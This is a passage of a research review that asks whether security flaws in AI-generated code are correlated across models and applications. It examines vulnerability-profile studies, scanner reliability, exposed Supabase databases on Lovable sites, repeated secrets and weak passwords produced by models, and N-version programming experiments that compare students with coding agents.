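| Model | Same feature (%) | Reworded prompt (%) | Same application type (%) | Other application types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
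| GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 23.2 | 33.9 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 21.4 | 31.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.2 | 25.1 | 41.4 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.3 | 29.8 | 36.1 | 52.8 |
| Composer | 43.9 | 35.5 | 46.4 | 57.3 |
| Grok Code | 31.4 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 57.3 |

The scores for reworded prompts are surprisingly low. Even for Composer, almost two thirds of the flaws appeared in only one of the five versions, and for Grok Code it was 88%. So a model given essentially the same request five times often makes different mistakes. The researchers did not run the identical prompt five times, so the scores don't separate the effect of the wording from the models' usual randomness.

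As with invented package names, these percentages count each distinct flaw once, so a few very common flaws could make up most of the flaws users get.

For every model, the last score is higher than the one before it, by about 17 points on average. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as a sign that the flaws come from a model's general coding habits rather than the type of application. But the two measures aren't comparable, because there are four times as many programs of other types in which a flaw can reappear. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of appearing in any program, whatever its type, and each type has 25 programs. If the flaw appears in at least one shop, it has about a 22% chance of appearing in another shop and an 87% chance of appearing in at least one of the 100 programs of other types.

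### Prediction compared with guessing

The researchers then used the profiles to predict flaws in the test applications. They counted a prediction as a hit if the scanner had found at least one of the predicted types.

With CodeQL's findings, 69.4% of the predictions were hits, compared with 10.1% for random guesses of the same length. With Semgrep's, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. Predictions listed an average of about five types of flaw for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep.

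Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. The guesses drew evenly from the 28 CodeQL types and 39 Semgrep types that a profile could contain, but some types are much more common than others, so someone could do better by always naming the most common ones, without knowing anything about the model. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers removed the three most common Semgrep types from both the predictions and the findings. The profiles still scored 63.6%, against 18.3% for random guesses. The profiles therefore capture more than a few common flaws, though a fixed list of common flaws would have been a fairer baseline.

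A prediction also counts as a hit if only one of its types is correct, and many of the predicted types were wrong. The scanners had found 54.4% of the types predicted for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% of those predicted for GPT-5.2, the second-highest share. For the five models other than Gemini 3 Pro, well over half of the predicted types were wrong on average.

This generous definition of a hit matters less because the predictions also did well on coverage, the share of an application's types of finding that the prediction included. For Claude Opus 4.5 with CodeQL, the hit rate and the coverage both averaged 85% across the five application types. Most of the test applications probably had only one or two types of finding, so a prediction that included one of them often included them all.

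The researchers also built the profiles without one type of application and then predicted the flaws in that type, which gives better evidence for general habits. No model's average hit rate fell by more than about six points, but the change varied widely between application types. Every model's hit rate fell from 100% to between 50% and 81% for online shops and rose for internal company tools.

The results for E2EDev were erratic. Many groups of programs scored either 0% or 100% because each contained only a few programs. These programs also averaged only 2.5 visible features, compared with 8.6 for the web applications, so there was less to base a prediction on.

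### Using the wrong model's profile

All these predictions assume that someone knows which model wrote the application. To measure how much this knowledge helps, the researchers also predicted each application's flaws from the profile of a different model, chosen at random. With Semgrep's findings, average coverage was 1.36 times as high with the correct model's profile as with the random one, a difference of 16.4 percentage points.

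From these two numbers, coverage works out to about 62% with the right profile and 46% with a wrong one. Random guesses averaged at most about 20% coverage, because coverage is zero without a hit and only 20.3% of them were hits. By this rough calculation, a profile from the wrong model had at least 60% of the right profile's advantage over random guessing.

So part of the pattern is specific to individual models, but most of it is not. The size of the model-specific part varies, with the hit rate falling by 25.7 points for Grok Code, 14.3 for Composer and 13.8 for Claude Opus 4.5. Kordonsky and colleagues point out that these drops are four to ten times as large as the variation between repeated runs. But the repeated runs used the same applications and changed only which wrong profile was applied. Each model had at most 25 test applications, so Grok Code's drop amounts to about six applications.

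The shared part has several possible causes, and the experiment can't separate them. The models may have learned the same habits from the same public code. The task itself may also lead to the same mistakes. For example, any login page needs a limit on password guesses, and whoever writes the page can forget it. Five of the six published profiles include a missing limit on requests, often for many different features.

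The set-up may also have contributed to the shared flaws. All six models worked inside Cursor, so they probably received some of the same background instructions, and the same scanners checked all the results. Applications written with different models in different tools might share fewer flaws than the ones in this experiment.

### Three assistants with identical prompts

In a smaller study from July 2026, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot. They asked each for three Python scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails to a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders.

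The review of the nine scripts produced 45 findings, which Claude Code reduced to 17 types by merging duplicates. Nine types appeared in code from all three assistants, and 14 in code from at least two. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the risk depends on the type of task, not the assistant.

That fits the result with the wrong profiles, but there were only nine scripts, and each assistant wrote each one only once. Claude Code also did the reviewing, and nobody confirmed its findings by hand. The researchers had told it to list no more than five problems per script. Since nine times five is 45, it must have listed exactly five every time, so the similar totals for the three assistants don't show whether their code was equally secure. A reviewer limited to five problems may also pick the same familiar ones whenever it sees a similar script.

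Some of the overlap comes from the prompts. One prompt was for a script that visits any web address the user enters, and the review criticised all three resulting scripts for not checking the address. The assistants may also not be independent, because Microsoft Copilot has long relied on OpenAI's models. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different set of models, whose code mostly had the same CWE types, though a few types appeared only with particular models.

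### What the scanners get wrong

The profiles predict scanner findings, some of which are false alarms. A human expert read the code behind a random sample of Kordonsky and colleagues' findings and judged that 82% of those from CodeQL and 74% of those from Semgrep were genuine insecure patterns. The paper doesn't give the sample size.

The researchers argue that the recurrence can't come from errors in one tool, because both tools showed consistent patterns. But a scanner that wrongly flags a harmless piece of code will flag it every time a model writes it, so false alarms recur as predictably as real flaws.

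The audit also doesn't cover flaws that the scanners missed. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared the same two tools with human judgements of 1,080 generated code samples. The humans considered 61% of the samples secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but only 65% of its reports matched the human judgements. CodeQL rated 80% secure, and 61% of its reports matched.

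Scanners can do even worse on flaws that an attacker has exploited. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) used BaxBench, the benchmark that attacks working web applications. Semgrep flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications that one DeepSeek model wrote. If scanners miss most exploitable flaws, a profile built from their findings can't show how strongly those flaws recur.

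### Evidence from running the code

Tests that run the generated code avoid this problem. In the largest, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) gave 119 short programming tasks to 32 models from seven companies. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, 380,800 in total. The researchers first tested whether each program worked, then ran it on an input designed to trigger one weakness.

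Nearly all working programs from nearly all models had two weaknesses, log injection and HTTP response splitting. Models also did badly on log injection in Veracode's tests. In response splitting, a visitor's text can add lines to the instructions that a server sends with a web page. The main exception was OpenAI's GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, but its successor lost part of that gain.

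The researchers read the flawed programs and found that models from different companies had written the same construction. For log injection, the programs wrote the visitor's message into the log without removing line breaks. Two developers who gave these tasks to different companies' models would very probably get the same flaw. This is stronger evidence of shared flaws than the scanner studies offer, though the benchmark averages only about four tasks per type of weakness, and the tasks are much smaller than real applications.

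Other weaknesses varied by model, as they did in the SusVibes benchmark. None of the working programs from OpenAI's newest large model had cross-site scripting vulnerabilities, but almost all of those from Alibaba's Qwen models did.

Sometimes the programming language matters more than the model. In tasks that required checking a digital signature, 73% of the working programs in Go and 71% of those in C were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python package won't run until the programmer names the signature method, so nearly every Python program named a safe one. The other languages' packages accepted code that didn't name one, and models from different companies made this same omission.

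### Programs that fail together

Two further studies directly measured whether separately generated programs fail together. They looked at wrong answers rather than security flaws, but unlike the scanner studies, they calculated how much overlap to expect by chance.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 competition problems to 12 models. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and compared which further tests each one failed. Two programs that independently fail 4 and 5 of 10 tests would share two failures on average (4 × 5 / 10). On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem shared significantly more failures than would be expected if they failed independently.

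Programs from the same model failed together more than programs from different models. The researchers had three programs vote on each answer, which would correct many errors if the programs failed independently. Three programs from one model achieved only 27% of the improvement expected from independent failures, and three from a mix of models achieved 44%, so using several models reduces the overlap in failures but leaves most of it in place. Changing the style of the prompt made little difference.

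Some of this overlap may come from the tests rather than the models. The calculation assumes that all tests are equally difficult, but many programs will fail a hard test, whoever wrote them. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary inputs from extreme ones to reduce this problem, but tests within each group can still differ in difficulty.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs on the same million random inputs. Coding agents had written the programs from one specification for a missile-defence calculation, using various models and three programming languages. On 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake, which appeared across different agents and languages. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed,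 and a study of one specification can't show how common such shared mistakes are.

### No human-written versions

Kordonsky and colleagues had no human-written versions of their applications, so their study can't show that models are more uniform than people. Human programmers' flaws may be just as easy to predict from visible features. Security testers have used a website's features to decide where to look for flaws since long before code models existed.

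Some of the data needed for a fair comparison exist. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected up to nine generated C++ programs and up to two human ones for each of 851 competition problems. They ran the programs with tools that detect memory and arithmetic errors, and found such errors in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. Each of the three models' error rates varied by no more than 1.8 percentage points across three rounds of generation.

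Mahmud and colleagues compared only rates, and a stable rate doesn't mean that the same errors recurred. The same data could also show how often two generated solutions to a problem share an error, and how often two human solutions do.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) has a human baseline for similarity in general, but not for flaws. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, programs within a contest gradually became more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no such change in their overall approach.

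The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers already liked to use 42, a reference to a joke in a comic novel. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% at ChatGPT's release to 91.9% in May 2026.

The convergence was strongest in details such as variable names and the code that loads data, and Burtch did not find it in the choice of machine-learning method. Burtch attributes this to contestants telling the assistant which method they want but leaving the small details to it. People often leave security checks out of their requests too, so these may converge in the same way. The study didn't measure this, and contestants competing for a better score have more reason to write different code than most programmers do.

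## The same flaws in live applications and public repositories

The programs in the previous section came from experiments. Looking for the same pattern in real software is harder because researchers rarely know which model wrote a program, or whether a model wrote it at all. Services that build whole websites with AI are an exception, since they often display their customers' work.

### Missing access rules on sites built with Lovable

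Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training create websites by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. Most sites need somewhere to store account and payment records. In early 2025 Lovable offered customers an easy connection to Supabase, a separate database service.

On most websites, a visitor's browser asks a program on the site's server for information, and that program decides what the visitor may see. On sites built with Lovable, the browser sent its requests straight to the database, using a key that every visitor receives. The only protection was a set of access rules inside the database, known as row-level security. A shop might have this rule:

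```sql
CREATE POLICY "Customers see their own orders"
ON orders FOR SELECT TO authenticated
USING ((SELECT auth.uid()) = customer_id);
```

An online shop's database may have a policy that lets logged-in customers read an order only if their user ID matches the one stored with it. If nobody has enabled row-level security for the orders table, the policy has no effect, and strangers can read every customer's orders. The shop still works normally, so its owner gets no warning.

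On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 people on a site built with Lovable. The next day he and a colleague ran a script on 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) reports that 170 of the projects (10.3%) had inadequate access rules, affecting 303 database addresses. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services.

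The true rate could be higher, because the script looked only at home pages and never logged in, and some of the 1,645 projects may have had no database to expose. But some tables are meant to be public, such as a list of products, and Palmer doesn't say how many of the 303 addresses held private data.

In April, another engineer found the problem independently. The engineer took 47 minutes to collect home addresses and personal debts from several Lovable sites, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025).

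Palmer says Lovable first denied there was an issue. In late April it introduced a security scan, which checked whether a site had access rules but not whether they were correct. A month later, Palmer could still read data on the original site and create a record marked as paid without paying. When Palmer published the flaw on 29 May, Lovable said it was "not yet where we want to be" on security. In April it had told users that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it also recommended a human review for sensitive data.

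### The model, the platform or the user

The US government's vulnerability database marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data (NVD, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*). That objection is about who is responsible for the flaw, and it doesn't explain why so many sites had it. People who chose Lovable because they couldn't program probably didn't know the access rules existed.

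The platform's design probably contributed most. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, told Albergotti that developers can safely give browsers direct access to a database, but that the odds of getting it right are "extremely low". Supabase's defaults added to the problem. In a separate advisory, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer explains that Supabase switched on row-level security for tables created in its dashboard, but not for tables created with SQL commands. A model that writes code would normally create tables with SQL.

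The model's contribution to these flaws is the hardest to judge. A model could have written correct rules every time, whatever the platform's defaults. Palmer did not give the same requests to several models on Lovable or to one model on several platforms, and both tests would be needed to measure the model's contribution.

The affected sites shared a cause, whatever it was, and one script found 170 of them in a day. No single update from Lovable could repair them all, so Palmer's advisory told owners to check and correct their own rules. But Palmer didn't scan any hand-built sites that use Supabase, so the case can't show that people working independently would have made the mistake less often.

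The same mistake has occurred outside Lovable's showcase. In January 2026, a breach of Moltbook, an AI-built social network, exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses within three days of the site's launch. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* attributes the breach to a Supabase database with no row-level security.

A much larger count from May 2026 concerns a different problem, the exposure of sensitive data. The security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Employees had often put internal tools online without basic access controls, perhaps more because they didn't realise the pages were public than because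 of any code a model wrote.

### The same secret in 1,182 applications

When someone logs in to a website, the site often gives their browser a token that records who they are and whether they are an administrator. The site signs the token with a secret. Anyone who knows the secret can produce a valid token for any user, so every site needs its own secret.

Bogdan Calin, a researcher at Invicti, which sells security scanners for websites, had models generate 20,656 web applications. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the prompts asked for production-ready software with many themes and technologies. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports that the same secret appeared in 1,182 of the applications (5.7%), which came from several models. Each model also tended to reuse particular secrets of its own. Default usernames and passwords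 recurred in the same way.

A repeated secret is much clearer evidence of correlation than a repeated type of flaw. A task can lead two programmers to the same type of flaw, but it gives them no reason to choose the same secret, and secrets are supposed to differ between sites. If the secrets had been long and random, the chance of any match among the 20,656 applications would be practically zero. Finding a repeated secret also doesn't require a scanner or a judgment about whether two flaws are the same.

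This comparison is with random choice, but people don't always choose secrets at random either. Calin thinks the models learned their secrets from human-written examples in public code, so people must have been repeating some of them already.

The applications were also never live. Calin counted every application that contained the secret anywhere in its files, but some developers would replace the secret before putting the site online. Calin showed on one application that knowing the secret was enough to become an administrator, but did not report how many of the 1,182 could be attacked this way.

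Calin found no mistakes that the models shared, apart from secrets, default logins and predictable page addresses. In Invicti's *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, he says that each model made occasional errors of its own. This seems to conflict with de Moura and colleagues, who found log injection in nearly all working programs from nearly all models. The results probably differ because Calin read only a few dozen applications closely and looked for serious flaws, whereas de Moura and colleagues tested for specific weaknesses one at a time.

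Calin also ran static-analysis tools on all the applications and got thousands of alerts. He checked perhaps a few hundred by hand and considered only about 20 of them real. The expert who audited Kordonsky and colleagues' findings accepted about three quarters or more of them. Calin may have accepted a smaller share partly because he applied a stricter standard, since the expert was judging whether the code was insecure in principle.

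### Passwords written by models

In early 2026 the security company Irregular asked models to generate passwords. A good password generator picks every character at random, which language models don't do. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave only 30 different passwords in 50 separate conversations, and one of them came up 18 times.

Of the 1,225 pairs of answers, 156 match, so two people who each asked Claude for a password this way would have had roughly a 13% chance of getting the same one.

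Password strength is usually measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed. A random 16-character password has about 98 bits. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had 27, based on how often each character appeared in each position. This estimate is too high because it treats the positions as independent, while Claude tends to repeat whole sequences. Someone who first guessed the password Claude generated most often would have been right 36% of the time.

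Irregular estimated the strength of a GPT-5.2 password from the probabilities the model assigned to each character. It estimated 20 bits for a password that should have had 120, which means about a million guesses would be enough to find it.

Passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also showed strong patterns, but these differed from Claude's. GPT-5.2 started nearly every password with the same letter, though it rarely repeated a whole password. Passwords are therefore correlated mainly among users of the same model. Raising the temperature made little difference. At Claude's highest setting, its most common password still came up twice in ten attempts.

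Coding agents can easily avoid the problem by running a program that generates random passwords. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did this when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but asking it to "suggest" one changed its behaviour. Agents also wrote their own passwords into database set-up files when the request hadn't mentioned a password. A developer who doesn't read those files won't know the password is there.

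Irregular searched GitHub for fragments typical of these passwords and found dozens of matches, including test code and set-up instructions. So passwords written by models reach public code. But dozens is very few for a site as large as GitHub, and Irregular doesn't show that any of these passwords protected a real system. A search of public code would also miss most passwords in use, since developers are supposed to keep those private.

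### Insecure templates in popular projects

Wang and colleagues make the most direct claim about correlated flaws in real software. They examined code changes in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. They write in the abstract that near-identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects, and suggest that shared models are spreading them.

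That would be evidence that the laboratory studies can't provide, but the paper gives no count of these templates and doesn't describe how the researchers compared them. Its detailed results cover only the types of flaw in code that the detector labelled as AI-written.

Those results depend on the study's unreliable style-based detector, and the test of that detector was also flawed. The human examples all dated from 2008 to 2010, to make sure that no model had written them, while the AI examples came from 11 recent models. A detector could therefore do well partly by telling old code from new. It might then label a modern programmer's work as AI-written because the code uses modern features and conventions.

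Several results suggest that this happened:

- TypeScript had the highest share of supposedly AI-written files, at 45.4%. The language came out in 2012, so the human examples couldn't include any of it.
- The detector attributed between 60% and 68% of contributions to AI throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. For 2023 and 2024, when far more people were using such tools, the figure was lower, at around 55%.
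- The detector attributed less than 25% of the vulnerabilities to AI. That is below its error rate of about 29% on human-written files, so people could have written all the vulnerable code.

The study's more specific findings have the same weakness. For example, the detector labelled as AI-written 50.7% of the code with one type of flaw in exported spreadsheets and 43.1% of the code with weak protection for stored passwords. Code models may tend to produce these flaws, or the flaws may be common in newer code whoever writes it. Vulnerabilities labelled AI-written were also more often open to attack over a network (86.8%, against 80.8% of those labelled human-written), but this may be because models write more web code.

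The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI does more harm than good. In one section, AI accounts for a larger share of the vulnerabilities introduced than of those fixed, in every language. In a later section on trends, AI accounts for a larger share of the fixes than of the vulnerabilities introduced. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Studies that count only code with an explicit AI label, such as a credit in the commit message, undercount AI-written code. *LLMVul* (2026), a collection of AI-written functions from real projects, found labels on only 7,018 of about 321,000 commits (2.2%). *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that searching for only one kind of label can undercount an agent's commits by a factor of up to 30.

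### Files that credit an AI tool

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025), Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for files with comments crediting ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot or two smaller tools. They started with 82,413 results. After removing duplicates, text files and files in unsuitable languages, they had 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, most of them attributed to ChatGPT.

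CodeQL found no CWE weakness in 87.9% of 7,117 files and reported 4,241 findings in the other 861. The 7,117 files exclude 586 in which the search phrase wasn't in a comment.

The 12.1% of files with findings is much lower than the 44% in the 2021 Copilot experiment, which used only tasks where a security mistake was likely. Even 12.1% may overstate insecurity, because the CWE catalogue includes untidy code as well as security flaws. In Copilot's Python files, 57% of the findings were for variables that the program sets but never uses.

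But CodeQL also misses many real flaws, and the sample is unusual. People who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be students or beginners, as Schreiber and Tippe note. The researchers also treated all code below the comment as AI-written. The first security finding typically came 43 lines below it, in code that a person may well have written.

The type of flaw depended more on the language than on the tool. In Python, 16.2% of ChatGPT's files and 18.5% of Copilot's had findings, compared with about 9% for both in JavaScript. That fits the laboratory results on shared flaws, but both tools used OpenAI's models. Schreiber and Tippe also had no human-written files for comparison and didn't check whether different projects contained the same flawed code.

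### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Since May 2025, Georgia Tech's SSLab has been looking for published vulnerabilities that came from AI-written code. By 24 March 2026, its *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 security advisories and listed 78 such vulnerabilities, 43 of them rated high or critical.

That is less than 0.2% of the advisories, but the percentage is a poor measure of how much AI-written code contributes. Only 24% of the advisories came with a known fix, and without one it is hard to trace who or what wrote the flawed code. Many developers also remove the labels that agents leave. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register that the 74 cases confirmed at the time were a lower bound. In *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 370 to 740. Zhao extrapolated this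 from a few projects that seem to be mostly AI-written.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. More AI-written code would explain the increase, but so would more labelling or more people searching for flaws. Three months of data are too few to tell these causes apart.

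The Radar's list is also weak evidence of correlation. About 20 of the 74 confirmed cases were in a single project, the AI assistant OpenClaw, which has had more than 300 advisories. Many flaws in one program don't show that separate programs share a flaw. The other recent entries range from a website that trusted requests from any other site to a cryptography library open to physical tampering. They could still have coding patterns in common that the short descriptions don't reveal, but checking this would require comparing the flawed code.

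AI also repairs published vulnerabilities. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found 448 reviewed advisories, in 183 GitHub repositories, for which the public record directly credits an AI agent with work on the fix. Nearly all of them date from the first nine months of 2026. That is several times as many as on the Radar's list, but the periods differ, and a label is probably easier to find on a recent fix than on the older code that caused the flaw. The credit also doesn't show whether a person or a model made the original mistake.

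## Copied code and independent programmers: how correlated human flaws are

Programs written by people also share flaws, because programmers copy code from the same websites, install the same packages, and sometimes make the same mistakes independently. Whether code models make flaws more correlated depends on how correlated flaws in human-written code already were.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

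The best-known measurement of correlated human flaws comes from research on software reliability. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams separately write the same program. The versions all run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in a thousand runs, two or more will fail together in only about three runs in a million.

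*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which takes points from a radar, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

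Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from that of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

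About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is mathematically correct, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers checked for only one of these.

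A shared education doesn't seem to explain this, since each of the common faults Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The student with the most experience of similar software also shared several faults with other students. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them trouble. They also suggested that testing catches unusual slips more easily than common misunderstandings, so the faults that survive are more likely to be shared.

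Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Other researchers have since replicated the main result, with varying amounts of overlap. But the result concerns wrong answers in small programs, and an attacker can't exploit most wrong answers.

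### Coding agents on the same task

Ron and colleagues gave coding agents Knight and Leveson's missile-defence specification, word for word. They also used the same number of random inputs and the same definition of a failure, so people and models can be roughly compared on one task.

| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
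| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Average inputs on which a pair both failed | 13 | 57 |

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as expected, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The agents' programs look less correlated by this measure, but it counts an input once, whether two programs failed on it or 18.

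The last row avoids that problem by looking at every possible pair of programs, and it follows from the published counts. For the students, Knight and Leveson list how many programs failed on each of the 1,255 inputs. Ron and colleagues give no such list, but they tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and report that 11,844 groups never had two members wrong at once. That figure and the average number of failures per group are consistent with the same 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs.

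The agents' programs failed about half as often as the students', but two agent programs chosen at random failed together more than four times as often as two student programs. Majority voting also helped the agents less. It cut their average number of failures to about a third, whereas Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that groups of three programs in the student experiment were about ten times as reliable as single programs.

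Nearly all of the agents' overlap comes from the shared geometry mistake. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Without that question in the specification, the agents might have shown almost no overlap. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test got it right, so not every supplier's programs made the mistake.

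The comparison also isn't entirely fair to either side. The students were mostly beginners by professional standards, and Shape of Code notes that people in later experiments made far fewer errors. The agents worked from a specification that had been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

The result fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion about testing. If agents rarely make careless slips, or catch them by running their code, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that seem correct to all of them.

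### Why independent programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. θ is low for easy inputs and high for hard ones. Its average over all inputs, E[θ], is the probability that one version fails.

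On any single input, two programmers who work separately both fail with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

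Littlewood and colleagues illustrate how large the effect can be with an invented program that has only five possible inputs. A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If versions failed independently, two would fail together about 0.003% of the time. They actually fail together 0.37% of the time, which is more than a hundred times as often and only slightly less often than a single version fails.

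Eckhardt and Lee wrote about inputs to a program, but the same algebra applies to coding tasks, some of which have a security pitfall. Suppose half of all tasks are safe, and on the other half 20% of programmers write a certain flaw. A random program then has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. Two programmers working separately on the same task both write it 2% of the time, because the chance is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) on the risky half of tasks and zero on the safe half. That is twice the 1% expected if their flaws were independent.

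Now suppose a model always writes the flaw on 10% of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average rate is also 10%, but two people who give it the same task both get the flaw 10% of the time. This is the most extreme monoculture possible at that average rate. Two C tasks in the 2021 Copilot experiment fit this pattern, because every suggestion for them was vulnerable.

The pairwise correlation between two versions puts this on a scale from 0 to 1:

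ρ = Var(θ) / (E[θ] × (1 − E[θ]))

In the example with programmers, ρ is 0.11, and in the all-or-nothing model it is 1. For the anti-missile programs, it works out to about 0.02 for the students and 0.15 for the agents. To show that models' flaws are more correlated than people's, one would have to show that difficulty varies more from task to task for models than for people.

All of this assumes that everyone works in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programmers who use different methods, such as different languages or ways of testing. If θA and θB are the chances of failure under methods A and B, then:

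P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance Cov(θA, θB) is positive if the same tasks are hard for both methods and negative if tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other. In the example above, suppose programmers using method B wrote the flaw only on the half of the tasks that are safe under method A. Each method would still have a 10% failure rate, but programs from A and B would never both have the flaw on the same task.

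Littlewood and colleagues say that nobody could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. A positive covariance still reduces the overlap if it is smaller than the variance within one method. But a different method that is much less reliable can make things worse, because its extra failures may outweigh the gain from diversity.

A person and a model can also count as two methods. *Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) compared 108 Java snippets from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with code that GPT-3.5 wrote for the same security-related questions. CodeQL flagged 83 of the human answers and 87 of the model's. The two sets of flagged answers overlapped by 79%, but chance alone would give about 65% because so many answers were flagged in both groups.

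In this small sample, the person and the model usually both wrote flawed code, but only 25% of the specific flaws were the same, so an attacker would often need a different exploit for each.

### Copied snippets, tutorials and shared packages

Much of the overlap in human flaws comes from copied code. In 2016, researchers collected 3,834 different pieces of security-related code from Stack Overflow discussions about Android. They labelled some by hand, trained a program to classify the rest, and judged about 30% of the total insecure. Then they searched 1,305,820 free apps from the Google Play store for the same code.

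"Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?" found at least one insecure snippet from the site in 196,403 Android apps (15% of those it examined). One of these snippets was in 180,388 of the apps. It switches off the check that an app is connected to the right server, so someone who can intercept the connection can pose as that server. Nearly all the apps with this kind of flaw contained code that someone had posted in a question, not an answer.

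A match doesn't prove that a developer copied the code from Stack Overflow. The snippet is mostly empty functions, which people could easily write themselves, and a popular package could have carried it into thousands of apps. Still, almost 14% of the apps had the same flaw before anyone was using code models. For comparison, the scan of Lovable's showcase, a sample from a single platform, found inadequate access rules in about 10% of the projects.

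Tutorials are another common source of copied code. In *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery*, Unruh, Shastry and colleagues (2017) ran six Google searches that a beginner in PHP, a language for websites, might try, and read the first five results for each. Nine of the 30 results contained code vulnerable to SQL injection or cross-site scripting.

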